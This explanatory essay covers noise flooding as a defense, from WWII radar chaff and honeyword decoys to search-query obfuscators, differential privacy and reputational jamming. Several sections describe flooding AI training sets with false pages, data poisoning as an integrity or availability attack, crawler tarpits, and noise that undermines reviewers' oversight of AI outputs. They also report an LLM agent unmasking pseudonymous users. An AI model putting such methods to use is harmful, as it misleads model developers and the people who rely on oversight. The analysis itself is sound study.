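# Deliberate noise flooding as a defense, and its effects on AI training data and human oversight

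## What noise flooding is and how it works

Noise flooding is the deliberate addition of so much false or meaningless material that an observer cannot easily find or trust the true material. People use it when they cannot hide the true material. Air forces used it against radar in the Second World War. Computer users later tried it against companies that log their searches, and in the 2020s artists and website owners began using it against AI companies that train models on web data.

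The clearest case of noise flooding comes from radar, as does one of the method's names, chaff. Chaff consists of strips of paper backed with aluminium foil, cut to half the wavelength of the enemy's radar so that they return echoes like those of an aircraft. Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) first dropped it in a raid on Hamburg on 25 July 1943. O'Dell, writing as a serving RAF officer, reports in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that 746 bombers released 92 million strips, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 bombers. One German controller told his pilots, "The enemy are reproducing themselves." The RAF lost 1.5% of its bombers that night, against 7.2% in a raid on the same city a year earlier in similar weather. Bombers and tactics had also changed, so chaff cannot account for the whole difference. But the RAF had suspended its jamming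 of German radio commands that night to see what chaff did, which makes the comparison better than most from wartime.

The advantage shrank within days, as losses in the next three raids on Hamburg rose to 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. German controllers stopped steering each fighter to a single bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the whole bomber stream, whose route the chaff marked out. German crews learned to home in on the bombers' radio emissions, which chaff does not produce. By early 1944 most night fighters carried a new radar on a frequency that the chaff did not affect, and in January the RAF was losing 6.3% of its bombers over Germany. Chaff kept working against the older radars that still aimed the guns. On one night in March 1944, strong winds scattered both the chaff and the bombers, and O'Dell attributes 50 of that night's 72 losses to radar-guided guns.

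Nautilus' *How to Obfuscate*, an extract from a 2015 book by the scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, calls chaff perhaps the purest example of obfuscation. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that its effect is brief, since the strips had to work only until the plane was out of the radar's range. Brief cover is enough for a bomber, but somebody who wants to keep a medical history private needs protection that lasts for life.

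Other cases of flooding share the structure of the Hamburg raid. A defender cannot hide what it needs to protect, and an observer watches a channel in which the real signal will appear. The defender puts many false signals into the same channel, so the observer must either spend effort sorting them or act on information that may be wrong. Third parties outside the contest also depend on the channel, like the inhabitants of Hamburg, whom the radar helped protect. *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*, an official history, puts the dead at between 40,000 and 50,000 by the beginning of August and credits chaff with a large part in the raids' success.

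"Defender" therefore describes a role and doesn't imply approval. During protests over the 2011 Russian parliamentary elections, thousands of automated Twitter accounts began posting gibberish and patriotic slogans under the hashtags that protesters used to share news and plans. The protesters' messages were lost among these posts. Whoever ran the accounts was the defender in this sense, and the flooding harmed everyone who followed the hashtags for information.

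### How flooding differs from hiding

Brunton and Nissenbaum use the broader term obfuscation. In *Internet Privacy*, a review of their book, Selinger (2015) explains that they use it for putting unclear or false information in an observer's way on purpose, so that watching people and gathering data about them becomes harder. Flooding is the part of obfuscation that works by volume. Shoppers who swap loyalty cards, for example, obfuscate their spending habits without flooding, because they don't add a mass of false purchases.

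Noise flooding leaves the real item readable and in plain view, so the item is safe only as long as the observer cannot tell it from the noise. Withholding instead keeps the item out of the channel, as when someone writes under a pseudonym or posts only where search engines cannot look. Encryption leaves the message in the channel but makes it unreadable without the key, and a well-designed cipher stays secure even if the observer knows exactly how it works.

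People accept this weaker protection because stronger kinds would often prevent them from doing what they set out to do. A search engine cannot answer a question it never receives, and a public website has to show its pages to visitors. In his Jotwell review of the book, Herbert Burkert describes obfuscation as a tool for situations where people cannot opt out and the other side has more information and power. In Brunton and Nissenbaum's account, its value there is relative, because it gains time and makes the observer's work harder.

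A single decoy succeeds when an observer mistakes one false item for the real one. Germany built decoy fire sites in the war that imitated a burning city, down to the sparks from tram cables, and according to O'Dell they drew up to 69% of the bombs on some raids. A flood can succeed even if the observer doesn't believe any of the signals. In France, an estimated six million drivers owned radar detectors that warn of speed checks. To defeat the detectors, the government set up devices that trigger the warning without measuring any speed. A driver may know that most of the warnings are false, but she still has to slow down or risk a ticket.

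### The arithmetic of decoys

Suppose one real item is among *k* perfect decoys, meaning that nothing the observer knows or can measure distinguishes them from the real item. The observer then has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of finding the real item in a single pick, or 1% with 99 decoys.

Decoys are rarely perfect, and observers filter. Let a filter keep a share *t* of real items and a share *f* of decoys. For each real item that enters, the filter lets through on average *t* real items and *kf* decoys. Over many such collections, an item that survives the filter is therefore real with probability

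*t* / (*t* + *kf*).

If the filter cannot tell the two apart, *f* equals *t* and the expression simplifies back to 1/(*k* + 1). The table uses *t* = 0.9, which means the filter discards one real item in ten.

| Decoys per real item (*k*) | Share of decoys the filter keeps (*f*) | Chance that a kept item is real |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.9 | 1% |
| 99 | 0.5 | about 2% |
| 99 | 0.1 | about 8% |
| 99 | 0.01 | about 48% |
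| 4,950 | 0.01 | about 2% |

A filter that lets through half the decoys barely helps the observer find the real item. If it lets through only one in a hundred, the observer has close to even odds of picking the real item, and the defender would need fifty times as many decoys to bring the odds back to what they were with the weaker filter.

*k* and *f* enter the formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. But a defender has to make and send every additional decoy, while an observer who discovers one feature that the decoys lack lowers *f* for all of them at once, including those not yet made. The German fighters with the new radar frequency had found such a feature. If *f* reaches zero, no number of decoys will help, so flooding depends more on how well the decoys imitate the real item than on how many there are.

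What counts as a good imitation depends on the observer's instrument. To the eye, a strip of foil looks nothing like a bomber.

Password security provides a measured test. Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed that a computer system store each user's password among 19 false ones, which they call honeywords or, borrowing the older word, chaff. A thief who steals the file and cracks it has to choose among 20 candidates, and trying a false one sets off an alarm. With perfect decoys the thief's first choice is right 5% of the time. (Juels and Rivest count the real password in their *k*, so they write the chance as 1/*k*.)

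*A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested four proposed methods of making decoys on 104 million real passwords from ten leaked collections. An attacker who knew only which passwords are popular found the real one at the first guess in 29% to 33% of cases. Better statistical models of how people choose passwords raised this to between 34% and 49%. An attacker who also knew facts such as the victim's name and birthday succeeded in 57% to 68% of cases. By the formula for perfect decoys, 19 honeywords gave as much protection as about two perfect decoys against the weakest attacker, and less than one against the strongest.

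The methods were flawed because they made decoys by replacing all or part of the password at random. Random replacements lose the meaning of a password like "john1981", so an attacker who knows that the user is called John and was born in 1981 can pick out the real password with little need for statistics. In the collections that Wang and colleagues could match with personal data, between 13% and 51% of users had built their passwords from such facts. The researchers concluded that random replacement cannot produce decoys as probable as the real password.

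*An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (2023) measures decoys against a stronger attacker, one who knows both how people choose real passwords and how the system generates false ones. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a defender should expect the enemy to know the method. The same assumption seems right for flooding tools that anyone can download and study.

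Poor decoys can still be useful when a wrong guess has serious consequences for the observer. Juels and Rivest suggest that even a 25% chance of catching a thief might be enough to expose the theft of a password file or deter the thief. An advertiser who shows someone the wrong ad loses almost nothing and can keep guessing, so the same chance of error gives people much less protection against advertisers.

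### Three targets, two kinds of damage

In the simple model, the observer wants to find one real item. This roughly fits a radar operator or a password thief, but much flooding has a different target.

Companies that profile people collect many pieces of data about each person and draw inferences from them together. TrackMeNot is a browser extension that floods these profilers with invented search queries, sent along with the user's own. A profiler does not have to classify every query correctly, and it has months of data in which to notice how the invented ones differ.

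The public is in a weaker position to judge, because most people have little time and almost no means of filtering what they hear. The Guatemalan bishop Juan José Gerardi was murdered in 1998, and the people threatened by the investigation planted evidence against somebody else. According to the Nautilus extract, which draws on a book by the journalist Francisco Goldman, they also produced too many witnesses and possible stories, so that onlookers would despair of ever learning the truth. This flood was aimed at the general public, whereas investigators and judges could be bribed or threatened.

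Developers who train AI models collect everything that passes their filters rather than searching for a particular item. The formula still holds, but it now gives the share of the training set that is genuine, and *k* is the ratio of false pages to real ones across everything they collect. That ratio is tiny for any flooder working against the entire web. If there is one false page for every 1,000 real ones, and a filter keeps 90% of the real pages and half of the false ones, about one page in 1,800 in the finished set is false. Since no flooder can bury the whole web, one who wants to affect the model has to hope that a small amount of false material does damage out of proportion to its share, or settle for making the collection more expensive.

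These two hopes correspond to a distinction from computer security. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an attack on availability as deliberate interference that keeps others from timely and reliable access to a system. An attack on integrity makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. In flooding, an availability attack wastes the observer's time, bandwidth or attention, and an integrity attack leads the observer to a wrong conclusion. Brunton and Nissenbaum made much the same distinction in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* (2011), between obfuscating to confuse an adversary and obfuscating simply to add to the time and cost of separating bad data from good. A crawler tarpit, which feeds endless generated pages to the programs that collect web data, is mainly an availability attack, while a page of plausible falsehoods that a model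 learns from is an integrity attack.

NIST classifies attacks by their effect rather than their method, so data poisoning (placing material in a training set to change or damage the model) can fall into either of two categories. It is an integrity attack if it makes the model give a particular wrong answer, and an availability attack if it makes the model so bad that nobody can rely on it.

### From web page to training set

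How a flood reaches an AI model depends on how developers turn web pages into training data. A program called a crawler automatically follows links from page to page and stores copies of what it finds. Other software extracts the text from each copy and discards menus, advertisements and code. Filters then drop pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly on some measure of quality, and a further step removes duplicates and near-duplicates. Developers call this sequence a curation pipeline. Its output is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Each step changes *f* for some decoys. Removing duplicates may reduce a million copies of one false page to a single copy. If the million false pages are all different, they may all survive that step but fail the quality filter.

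Some AI systems also fetch pages when answering a question, which is called retrieval. A false page fetched this way can affect the answer even if it was never in a training set.

Oversight of AI outputs means that people can check what a system produces and correct or stop it. A reviewer reads an answer, a summary or some code, compares it with what they know or can look up, and decides whether to accept it. Flooding can put errors into the output and also add noise to the sources that a reviewer would use to catch those errors. Reviewers have limited time to check either.

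## Hiding personal data among decoys

Search engines, advertising networks and AI chatbots record what people ask and click, and most people cannot avoid this without giving up the service. Brunton and Nissenbaum's theory of obfuscation starts from this problem. In *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, they wrote that refusal "is not a practical option" because many essential transactions involve data collection. Slate (2015), introducing an interview with Brunton, called the arrangement disempowering because work and private life depend on systems that ordinary users know very little about.

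In the second part of the argument, as Selinger describes it, Brunton and Nissenbaum hold that the major technology companies actively keep people ignorant of how the companies mine data. Someone who doesn't know what a company can infer cannot tell which facts to hold back. In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, the computer scientists Peddinti and Saxena point out that a search engine can estimate a person's income from the brands she looks up.

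In a talk at MIT, which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman moderated and wrote up, Nissenbaum said that users can interact with a search engine only through their queries, so any resistance has to go through those queries. She called obfuscation a "weapon of the weak" and conceded that it might also be a weak weapon. The political scientist James C. Scott had used the phrase for the ways Malaysian peasants resisted authority when they lacked the means to rebel.

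When people ask whether obfuscation works, Nissenbaum replies, "Works for what?" A man who robbed a bank in Monroe, Washington, in 2008 had advertised for road workers to come to a job interview in the same outfit he would be wearing. A dozen turned up, and he got away in the crowd. He needed the decoys to work for only a few minutes. People who swap loyalty cards want deniability, so that nobody can confidently attribute a given purchase to them. Others want to protest, and it may even help them if the company notices.

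Whether obfuscation works also depends on who is looking for the data. Brunton and Nissenbaum write in the International Workshop on Obfuscation's *Workshop Report* that it may work against a jealous spouse or a boss but fail against someone with more computing power, money or legal authority.

The theory is realistic in allowing for several goals, but this also makes it easy for developers to defend a tool that fails at one goal by claiming another. *Web Privacy* (Houssiau et al.) cites a review that found flaws in every search obfuscator it evaluated, and notes that some developers answered such criticism by saying their goal was to protest mass data collection. Protest is a real goal, but many people who install a privacy tool presumably want privacy, so it's fair to ask first whether the decoys conceal anything.

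### TrackMeNot

In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and a reporter identified some of them. That August Howe, Nissenbaum and Vincent Toubiana released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a user's searches among invented ones. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) counted more than 350,000 downloads.

The extension starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and published popular searches. It picks a phrase and sends it to the search engine at intervals that vary randomly around a rate the user chooses. Sometimes it first cuts the phrase down to its longest word or puts it in quotation marks. It can also send a burst of related queries, since people often rephrase a search several times. Each decoy includes the same technical details as the user's own requests, such as the browser version, so those details don't reveal which searches are fake.

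The extension sometimes follows a link in the results, avoiding advertisements that earn the search engine money. It then replaces an old phrase on the list with a new one from the results page. It also takes phrases from the results of the user's real searches, so over time the list drifts toward her interests and no two users send the same decoys. In an example from Nautilus, someone who searched for "good wifi-cafe Chelsea" might also appear to have searched for "Savannah kennels" and "telescoping halogen light".

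TrackMeNot does not hide the user's network address or cookies, so the stream of queries can still be linked to that user. If she types her own name into a query, the search engine receives that too.

The security technologist Schneier (2019), in *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool*, doubts that random noise does much to obscure a signal, though he thinks it might be enough against companies that track people for money. Suppose a person searches 50 times in a month for one illness, and a tool adds 5,000 decoys spread evenly over 1,000 topics, including the illness. The log then holds about 55 searches for the illness and about five for each of the other topics. The search engine can infer the person's interest in the illness without classifying any query as real or decoy, even though there are 100 decoys for every real search. To hide that interest, the tool would have to search for other topics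 about as often as the person searches for the illness.

TrackMeNot's decoy queries drift toward the user's interests, which makes a single real query harder to pick out. But Peddinti and Saxena observe that the search engine can see the user's general area of interest with or without the tool.

In 2010, Peddinti and Saxena tested whether a search engine could tell a user's individual searches from the decoys that TrackMeNot generates. They took 60 users from the AOL logs, which cover three months, and treated the first two months as the history a search engine would already have. They then replayed each user's third month of searches to Google with a copy of TrackMeNot running alongside. A separate copy ran for a week and produced 42,334 decoys. They used these decoys and the users' old searches to train standard machine-learning classifiers to distinguish real searches from decoys.

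The classifiers identified 48.88% of the real queries on average and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. At those rates, the formula for imperfect decoys gives about 2,400 decoys per real search before a query they labeled real was as likely to be a decoy as a real search. In the group of users with the highest rate of mistaken decoys, 0.29%, about 120 would be enough. The search engine can still build a profile from the roughly half of real queries it identifies.

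Sending more decoys hardly helped hide the real searches. Peddinti and Saxena ran one user's searches at five decoy rates, up to ten a minute, and their best method found 56.25% of the real queries at every rate. A simpler method found only 6% at the second-fastest rate and none at the fastest, but a search engine would use the better method.

The attack depended heavily on having the user's own search history. Classifiers trained on a different person's old searches found none of the real queries of the three users tested. The classifiers also found only about 12% of the real queries of people who had searched ten times or fewer, whereas for a few users they found every one. Somebody who installs the tool before the search engine has a record of her searches is therefore much safer than somebody who installs it after years of searching.

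Two features of the experiment favor the attacker. The average uses the best result from several classifiers, but a search engine could pick the best one only if it already knew whether some of the queries were real. The real queries also dated from 2006, while the decoys came from later news feeds, so words from later news may have helped identify the decoys. Peddinti and Saxena argue that most queries don't depend on the date. But they used free software with few changes and only two months of search history, and a search engine could do better because it has far more skill and data. I would not rely on the exact percentage, but the defense does have this weakness.

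*TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper on a redesign of the tool, acknowledges that the first versions were fairly simplistic and gave no strong guarantee of privacy. Howe partly defends the tool in *Surveillance Countermeasures*, arguing that a search engine can easily detect its use from the jump in queries but may be unable or unwilling to remove the decoys. Howe adds that analysts reportedly spend 80% or more of a project's time cleaning and preparing data, so even a little extra noise adds to their work. The added work looks small in this case, since Peddinti and Saxena needed only free software and a week of decoys.

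### AdNauseam

In 2014 Howe, Nissenbaum and the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv released AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on advertisements automatically. Howe and Nissenbaum's *Engineering Privacy and Protest* describes how it works. The extension checks everything a page tries to load against the lists that ad blockers use. It blocks invisible trackers but lets visible ads download, then hides them. It records where each ad leads and keeps a copy in a "vault", where the user can see what advertisers have shown her. Finally, it requests the destination of some of the ads, as a browser would after a real click. It doesn't run any code that comes back, in case the ad carries malware, and it leaves alone the ads on sites that promise not to track visitors.

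With the default settings, the user sees no ads from sites that track her, so she makes no real clicks on those ads for the decoys to hide. The decoys mainly spoil the statistics that advertising networks compile about everyone, and they may make advertisers pay for worthless clicks and so distrust the networks. Howe and Nissenbaum call the first effect social privacy, because it could also protect people who have never heard of the tool.

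AdNauseam lets users set the share of ads it clicks, and this choice involves a trade-off between social privacy and protest. If it clicks every ad, the network will probably notice and may discard all of that user's clicks. The user has then protested and avoided being profiled by clicks, but the decoys don't distort the network's statistics. If it clicks rarely, the decoys are more likely to stay in the statistics, but nobody notices the protest.

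Zuckerman expected the ad networks to discard most of the clicks, because people click on a tiny fraction of one percent of banner ads and software that clicks on many of them is a familiar tool of fraud. Nissenbaum answered that this would be good, because the network would have removed the user from its system.

Howe and Nissenbaum also doubted that all of AdNauseam's clicks were counted. Some ad networks respond to a click with code and count the click only if that code runs, and AdNauseam stops it from running. In 2017, they still left it to future work to show that the clicks registered and changed a user's profile.

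A later test, which MIT Technology Review published in January 2021, provided the first half of that evidence. Nissenbaum and her collaborators opened advertiser and publisher accounts with Google and let AdNauseam click on ads on a test site. Google charged the advertiser account and credited the publisher account, which earned $100. It even accepted clicks from three of four automated browsers. The technology news site Input reported that Google failed to filter out most of the clicks, although the company says it can detect false ones.

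Zuckerman's prediction therefore failed in this test, at least at small scale. But a billing record doesn't show whether anyone's profile changed, and it may not have. Networks choose ads to suit a person's existing profile, so clicking on all of them at the same rate might only confirm it.

The test also came four years after Google had banned AdNauseam from its Chrome store. By the time of the ban, the makers had distributed about 50,000 copies. Google said that an extension must have a single clear purpose, and it also blocked manual installation. People who want to add decoys to a company's data may well depend on that company's software to do it.

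### Noise with a guarantee

TrackMeNot protects its users only until someone finds a feature that separates the decoy queries from the real ones, and nobody can predict when that will happen. Statisticians and cryptographers have designed other kinds of noise whose protection they can calculate.

In 1965 the economist Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask embarrassing questions in a survey, now called randomized response. Suppose the question is whether somebody has taken an illegal drug. The respondent spins a pointer where the interviewer cannot see it. With probability 0.75 it lands on "I have taken the drug" and with probability 0.25 on "I have never taken the drug". The respondent says only whether that statement is true. If 200 of 1,000 respondents have taken the drug, the answers on average come out like this:

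| | Say yes | Say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have taken the drug | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Have never taken it | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

More than half of the people who say yes have never taken the drug, so each of them can credibly deny it. But the researcher knows the odds of the pointer and can work back to the total. Let *π* be the true share of drug takers, *p* the chance of the first statement and *λ* the share of yes answers. Then

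*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*), so *π* = (*λ* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

With the numbers in the table, (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 gives 0.2, which is the true share. The noise raises the standard error to about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had answered a direct question honestly. The researcher would need nearly six times as many respondents to match that precision.

Respondents have only partial deniability. An interviewer who thought it 20% likely that a respondent had taken the drug should raise that to 43% after a yes and lower it to 8% after a no. Moving *p* closer to 0.5 would protect respondents better, but at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information, so the total can't be estimated.

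Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined in 2006, turns this idea into a general standard. A procedure meets the standard at level *ε* if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. In Warner's survey, a drug taker says yes with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25. The factor is three, so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1. One answer can therefore change the odds that a respondent takes drugs by at most a factor of three. Here a yes raises them from 1:4 to 3:4, which is the 43% probability given above. The limit holds whatever else the observer knows and whatever methods she uses.

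Repeating the question weakens the guarantee. If the interviewer asked it on 100 days, with a fresh spin each time, a drug taker would say yes about 75 times and anyone else about 25 times, so drug takers could no longer plausibly deny it. Under the standard, this loss can be tracked by adding up the *ε* of each answer. TrackMeNot's users face the same accumulating loss over months of searching, but they have no measure of it.

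Randomized response also needs a collector who agrees to ask questions this way and will accept totals. It hides each person's answer while keeping the statistics accurate, whereas AdNauseam's makers want to make the statistics unreliable.

In 1998, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed another kind of calculable noise, called chaffing and winnowing. The sender and the intended reader share a secret key. The sender splits a message into numbered packets, leaves the text readable, and attaches to each packet a short code computed from its contents and the key. The sender then mixes in chaff packets with the same numbers but different text and random codes. The reader recomputes every code and discards the packets that don't match. An eavesdropper can read every packet but can't tell which codes are valid without the key. If each packet holds a single bit and is paired with a chaff packet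 holding the opposite bit, a 100-bit message is one of 2^100 equally plausible messages.

Rivest's chaff works because the sender trusts the recipient with the key that separates real messages from chaff. A search engine has to read a query to answer it, so the user would have to give the key to the party they are hiding the query from.

### Decoys for chatbots and AI agents

Software for chatbot users faces the same obstacle. *PromptPET* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a sensitive word in a question with a blank and gives the chatbot two ways to fill it, such as "therapist" and "dentist". The chatbot answers both versions under separate labels, and the tool, like Rivest's reader, discards the decoy, keeping only the answer to the real question. But the chatbot receives both versions in readable form, so its operator has at least an even chance of guessing which is real. The rest of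 the question may also reveal it, since a question about panic attacks fits a therapist much better than a dentist.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers a different observer, one who watches an AI agent's network traffic as it looks things up on the web. Its defense borrows from TrackMeNot. For each real request, the system generates a decoy on the same broad topic but with a different framing or purpose. It carries out both at once, so the observer sees traffic from both, and shows the user only the real result. The system can also estimate the user's traits and write the decoy as an invented person with, say, a different religion or different politics.

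Decoys of this kind could provide a second set of interests as strong and coherent as the real one, which TrackMeNot lacked. In Nautilus magazine, Brunton and Nissenbaum describe an earlier plan for such decoys, in a patent that Apple acquired in 2012. It proposes software "clones" of a person that have their own email addresses and hobbies and go offline when the person does.

If the system keeps the same invented person for months, the observer sees two consistent people and has a 50% chance of picking the real user, however many requests the system sends. If it invents a new person each time, only the real user's traits keep recurring. Hiding the user convincingly would require many invented people, each maintained for as long as the user is online, and each of their requests takes as much computing as a real one.

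### Old decoys and better observers

Decoy search queries may have to work for much longer than the chaff dropped over Hamburg, which had to confuse a radar operator for only a few minutes. A search engine can keep a decoy for as long as it keeps the real query, and analyze both again whenever its methods improve. Brunton and Nissenbaum acknowledge this problem in the International Workshop on Obfuscation report, writing that "what seems hidden today may be revealed tomorrow".

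Decoys become easier to detect over time. A user can install a better tool next year, but she cannot improve the decoys she has already sent, while an observer can apply a new filter to the entire archive. Later events can also expose decoys. If someone's log shows searches for five illnesses and she then starts buying medicine for one of them, the other four look like decoys.

Peddinti and Saxena's experiment was itself this kind of re-analysis, because people had typed those queries four years earlier without knowing that researchers would use them to train classifiers.

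Language models have since greatly reduced the effort such work takes. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles from the forum Hacker News and interview transcripts from the AI company Anthropic. The agent identified the people behind them with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. The researchers also built a method for matching two collections of pseudonymous text. A language model extracts details that bear on identity, a search by meaning finds likely matches, and the model then reasons about the best candidates to rule out false matches. In one test, the researchers split individual Reddit users' histories by date and matched the earlier part to the later.

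Lermen and colleagues studied pseudonyms rather than decoys, so their work doesn't measure how well a flood of decoys would hide real queries. But a model that can match two bodies of text to the same person might also be able to identify which queries in a log came from one person. TrackMeNot's decoys, which come from news feeds and search results, would probably be easy to separate from real queries. Decoys written by a language model to fit one invented person would be harder to separate, at least for models of the same generation.

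How much a later discovery matters depends on the goal. The bank robber loses nothing if the police work out his method the next day, and a protest has still taken place even if its decoys are later filtered out. But someone who wanted deniability about an illness loses it once a better filter can separate her real searches from the fake ones, and she may have searched more freely because she trusted the decoys.

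Better analysis would not defeat Rivest's chaff, but if the key leaked, anyone who had stored the packets could remove the chaff at once. Warner's respondents are even safer. Nobody recorded where the pointer landed, so a later analyst has nothing to recover.

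## Flooding the record with false claims about oneself

TrackMeNot and AdNauseam add false data to records that companies keep. A related proposal is to add many conflicting false accusations to one's own public record so that readers stop believing any of them. The practice has no established name, but "reputational jamming" describes it by analogy with radio jamming.

The proposal dates from the 1990s and the cypherpunks, a group of programmers and activists who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. The lawyer Mike Godwin traced its history in Reason's *What If Widespread Disinformation Is the Solution to Fake News?* (2019). He first heard it from Eric Hughes, a mathematician who helped found the group. Hughes described a "libel service" that customers would pay to defame them at random online. Whenever somebody wrote something bad about a customer, the customer could say it probably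 came from the service. Readers would have no way to know, so they would hesitate to believe anything too terrible.

The computer scientist Matt Blaze had a related idea, the Encyclopedia Disinformatica, which would mix plenty of false information with the true. Blaze wanted to teach readers to check even sources that look mostly reliable, so the encyclopedia would not have protected anyone in particular.

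Neal Stephenson, who knew the cypherpunks, worked out a detailed version in his novel *Fall, or Dodge in Hell*. Strangers online abuse a woman named Maeve and publish her private details after she appears on television beside a well-known engineer. A programmer named Pluto counts just over 73,000 different defamatory statements about her and offers to add many more if she promises not to sue him. His bots would divide their posts evenly among many different insults, because casual readers would believe an insult that most posts repeated. Pluto would also announce the campaign and publish statistics on it, so that even credulous readers would realize the posts were nonsense.

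In other proposals, the person does not announce the flood. In 2006 a student teacher posted a photo of herself in a pirate hat with the caption "Drunken Pirate", and she was denied a teaching degree because of it. *Forgive and Forget* (Bishop, Butler and colleagues, 2013) cites her case to argue that people need a way to live down records they cannot delete. One suggestion is to release large amounts of similar but false information, convincing enough that viewers cannot pick out the true item. This can hurt the person if the information is damaging, since readers who don't know about the flood may believe any part of it.

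Harmless falsehoods avoid that problem. In *Decoy Personas for Safeguarding Online Identity Using Deception*, Zeltser (2013) suggests that people set up fake social media profiles under their own names, with inaccurate details, to mislead scammers who collect personal facts. The profiles need regular updates to look real, and a reader of the article pointed out that most social media sites ban them.

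### Burying bad news under good news

Companies already sell another kind of flooding as reputation management. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Reputation management* defines this as a paid, professional strategy of publishing material widely to hide negative information and amplify positive news. Unlike a jammer, who wants readers to see accusations and disbelieve them, a reputation manager tries to keep readers from finding them.

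Graeme Wood described the business in *Scrubbed* (New York magazine, 2013). US prosecutors had charged Phineas Upham with helping his mother hide money from the tax authorities. They dropped the charges in 2012, but reports of the case still ranked high in searches for his name. Wood's news alerts turned up obscure websites that had named Upham "Head Finance Curator" and "Philanthropist of the Month". The sites looked flimsy, especially beyond the first page. In a passage that Zeltser quotes, Wood calls such pages "white-noise websites, engineered to drown out an ugly signal", and suggests that their makers design them more for search engines than for people. The service reportedly cost $10,000 a month.

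Some firms also invent namesakes for their clients. The Society Pages describes personal websites, with stock photographs, for many fake professionals who share a client's name. These sites hide news of the client's fraud conviction. The digital rights group Qurium (2023) linked at least 600 fake news sites to Eliminalia, a Spanish firm that used them to push reports of corruption down Google's results.

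These firms rely on few people looking past the first page of search results, so they don't need anyone to believe the false pages. But they do need secrecy, whereas a libel service needs publicity. Fortune (2016) reported on fake lawsuits that somebody had apparently used to get articles removed from search results, and noted that exposure could bring the articles renewed attention, which is known as the Streisand effect.

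### The argument for jamming

The case for jamming has four steps:

1. Readers notice the flood.
2. They cannot tell true claims from false ones.
3. They therefore discount every claim about the person.
4. The person ends up better off.

A short calculation shows why discounting would be rational. Suppose a reader thinks it 5% likely that an official takes bribes. The chance that somebody will accuse the official of it online is 40% if she does and 2% if she doesn't. An accusation is therefore 20 times as likely if she is guilty, so a reader who finds one should raise the odds of guilt from 1:19 to 20:19, or a probability of about 51%.

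Now suppose the official announces a campaign of random slander, which has a 90% chance of including a bribery claim whether or not she takes bribes. The reader will find such a claim with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.6), or 94%, if she is guilty, and 1 − (0.1 × 0.98), or about 90%, if she is innocent. Since these probabilities are nearly equal, the reader's estimate stays at about 5% after finding a claim, even if that claim is a true accusation.

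The result depends on the slander being as convincing as a real accusation. Suppose real accusers give names and dates, and the campaign has only a 1% chance of producing a bribery claim with that much detail. A reader who ignores vaguer claims can then learn nearly as much as before the campaign.

| Campaign | Chance of finding the claim if she is guilty | Chance if she is innocent | Reader's estimate after finding it |
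|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| Slander as convincing as a real accusation | 94% | 90% | 5% |
| Slander that rarely has as much detail | 41% | 3% | 42% |

The calculation also assumes that the campaign is no evidence of guilt, but a guilty official has more reason to start one. If guilty officials are three times as likely as innocent ones to do so, the announcement alone should raise the reader's estimate of the probability of guilt from 5% to 14%. For an official who faces an accusation, 14% is still far better than 51%. But 98% of innocent officials will never face one, and they would have been better off doing nothing.

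### Seeing the flood and sorting it

Readers can notice a flood only if they see enough of it or hear the announcement, and many would probably see very little. *Deepfakes* are realistic images, audio or video fabricated or altered with AI. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached only small audiences. Highly realistic fabrications were rare but attracted more engagement than most other political categories. If a jamming campaign spread in the same way, readers would tend to see its most plausible claims without the absurd ones that reveal the campaign.

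Search engines also show people a small selection of what is online. The New York Times reporter Aaron Krolik tested this on himself and described it in an article that the NZ Herald republished. He posted an awkward selfie on five websites that publish anonymous complaints about people, and called himself a "loser who will do anything for attention". Within a month there were 21 copies on 15 sites. After three months, Bing suggested adding "loser" to a search for his name, and the top image in his Google results came from one of the complaint sites. The sites did not let him delete the posts, and removal services would have charged about $20,000.

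Krolik repeated one insult, so he did not test contradictory claims of the kind Pluto planned. But his results show how easily a false claim can spread without its explanation. Anyone who searched for his name could see the insult with no note beside it explaining that he had written it himself.

Readers who know about a flood may still be able to tell the true claims from the false ones. Random slander lacks the details of a real accusation, much as randomly made honeywords lack the details of a real password. A real accusation often names a place or a witness, which a journalist can check. To imitate it, the jammer would have to invent detailed crimes, perhaps involving other people, and some readers would believe them. Pluto's insults avoid this problem because a word like "idiot" has no details to check. Jamming therefore looks better suited to vague abuse than to documented wrongdoing.

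Many readers don't judge a claim by its details. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined how people reacted to a fake recording of the Sudanese general al-Burhan, which an Israeli news presenter had shared on Twitter. Most distrusted it, mainly because it conflicted with their political views. Common reasons included distrust of the source (37%) and support for the general (15%). Some people believed the recording and rejected only the presenter's account of what it meant. In Stephenson's novel, too, the scheme works on a large share of the public, while the rest go on believing whatever suits them. Such readers would accept or dismiss accusations depending on whether they like the person accused.

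### The liar's dividend

The best experimental evidence on whether readers discount true claims concerns the liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person gains by calling true evidence fake when people know fakes are common. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in *Deep Fakes* (2019).

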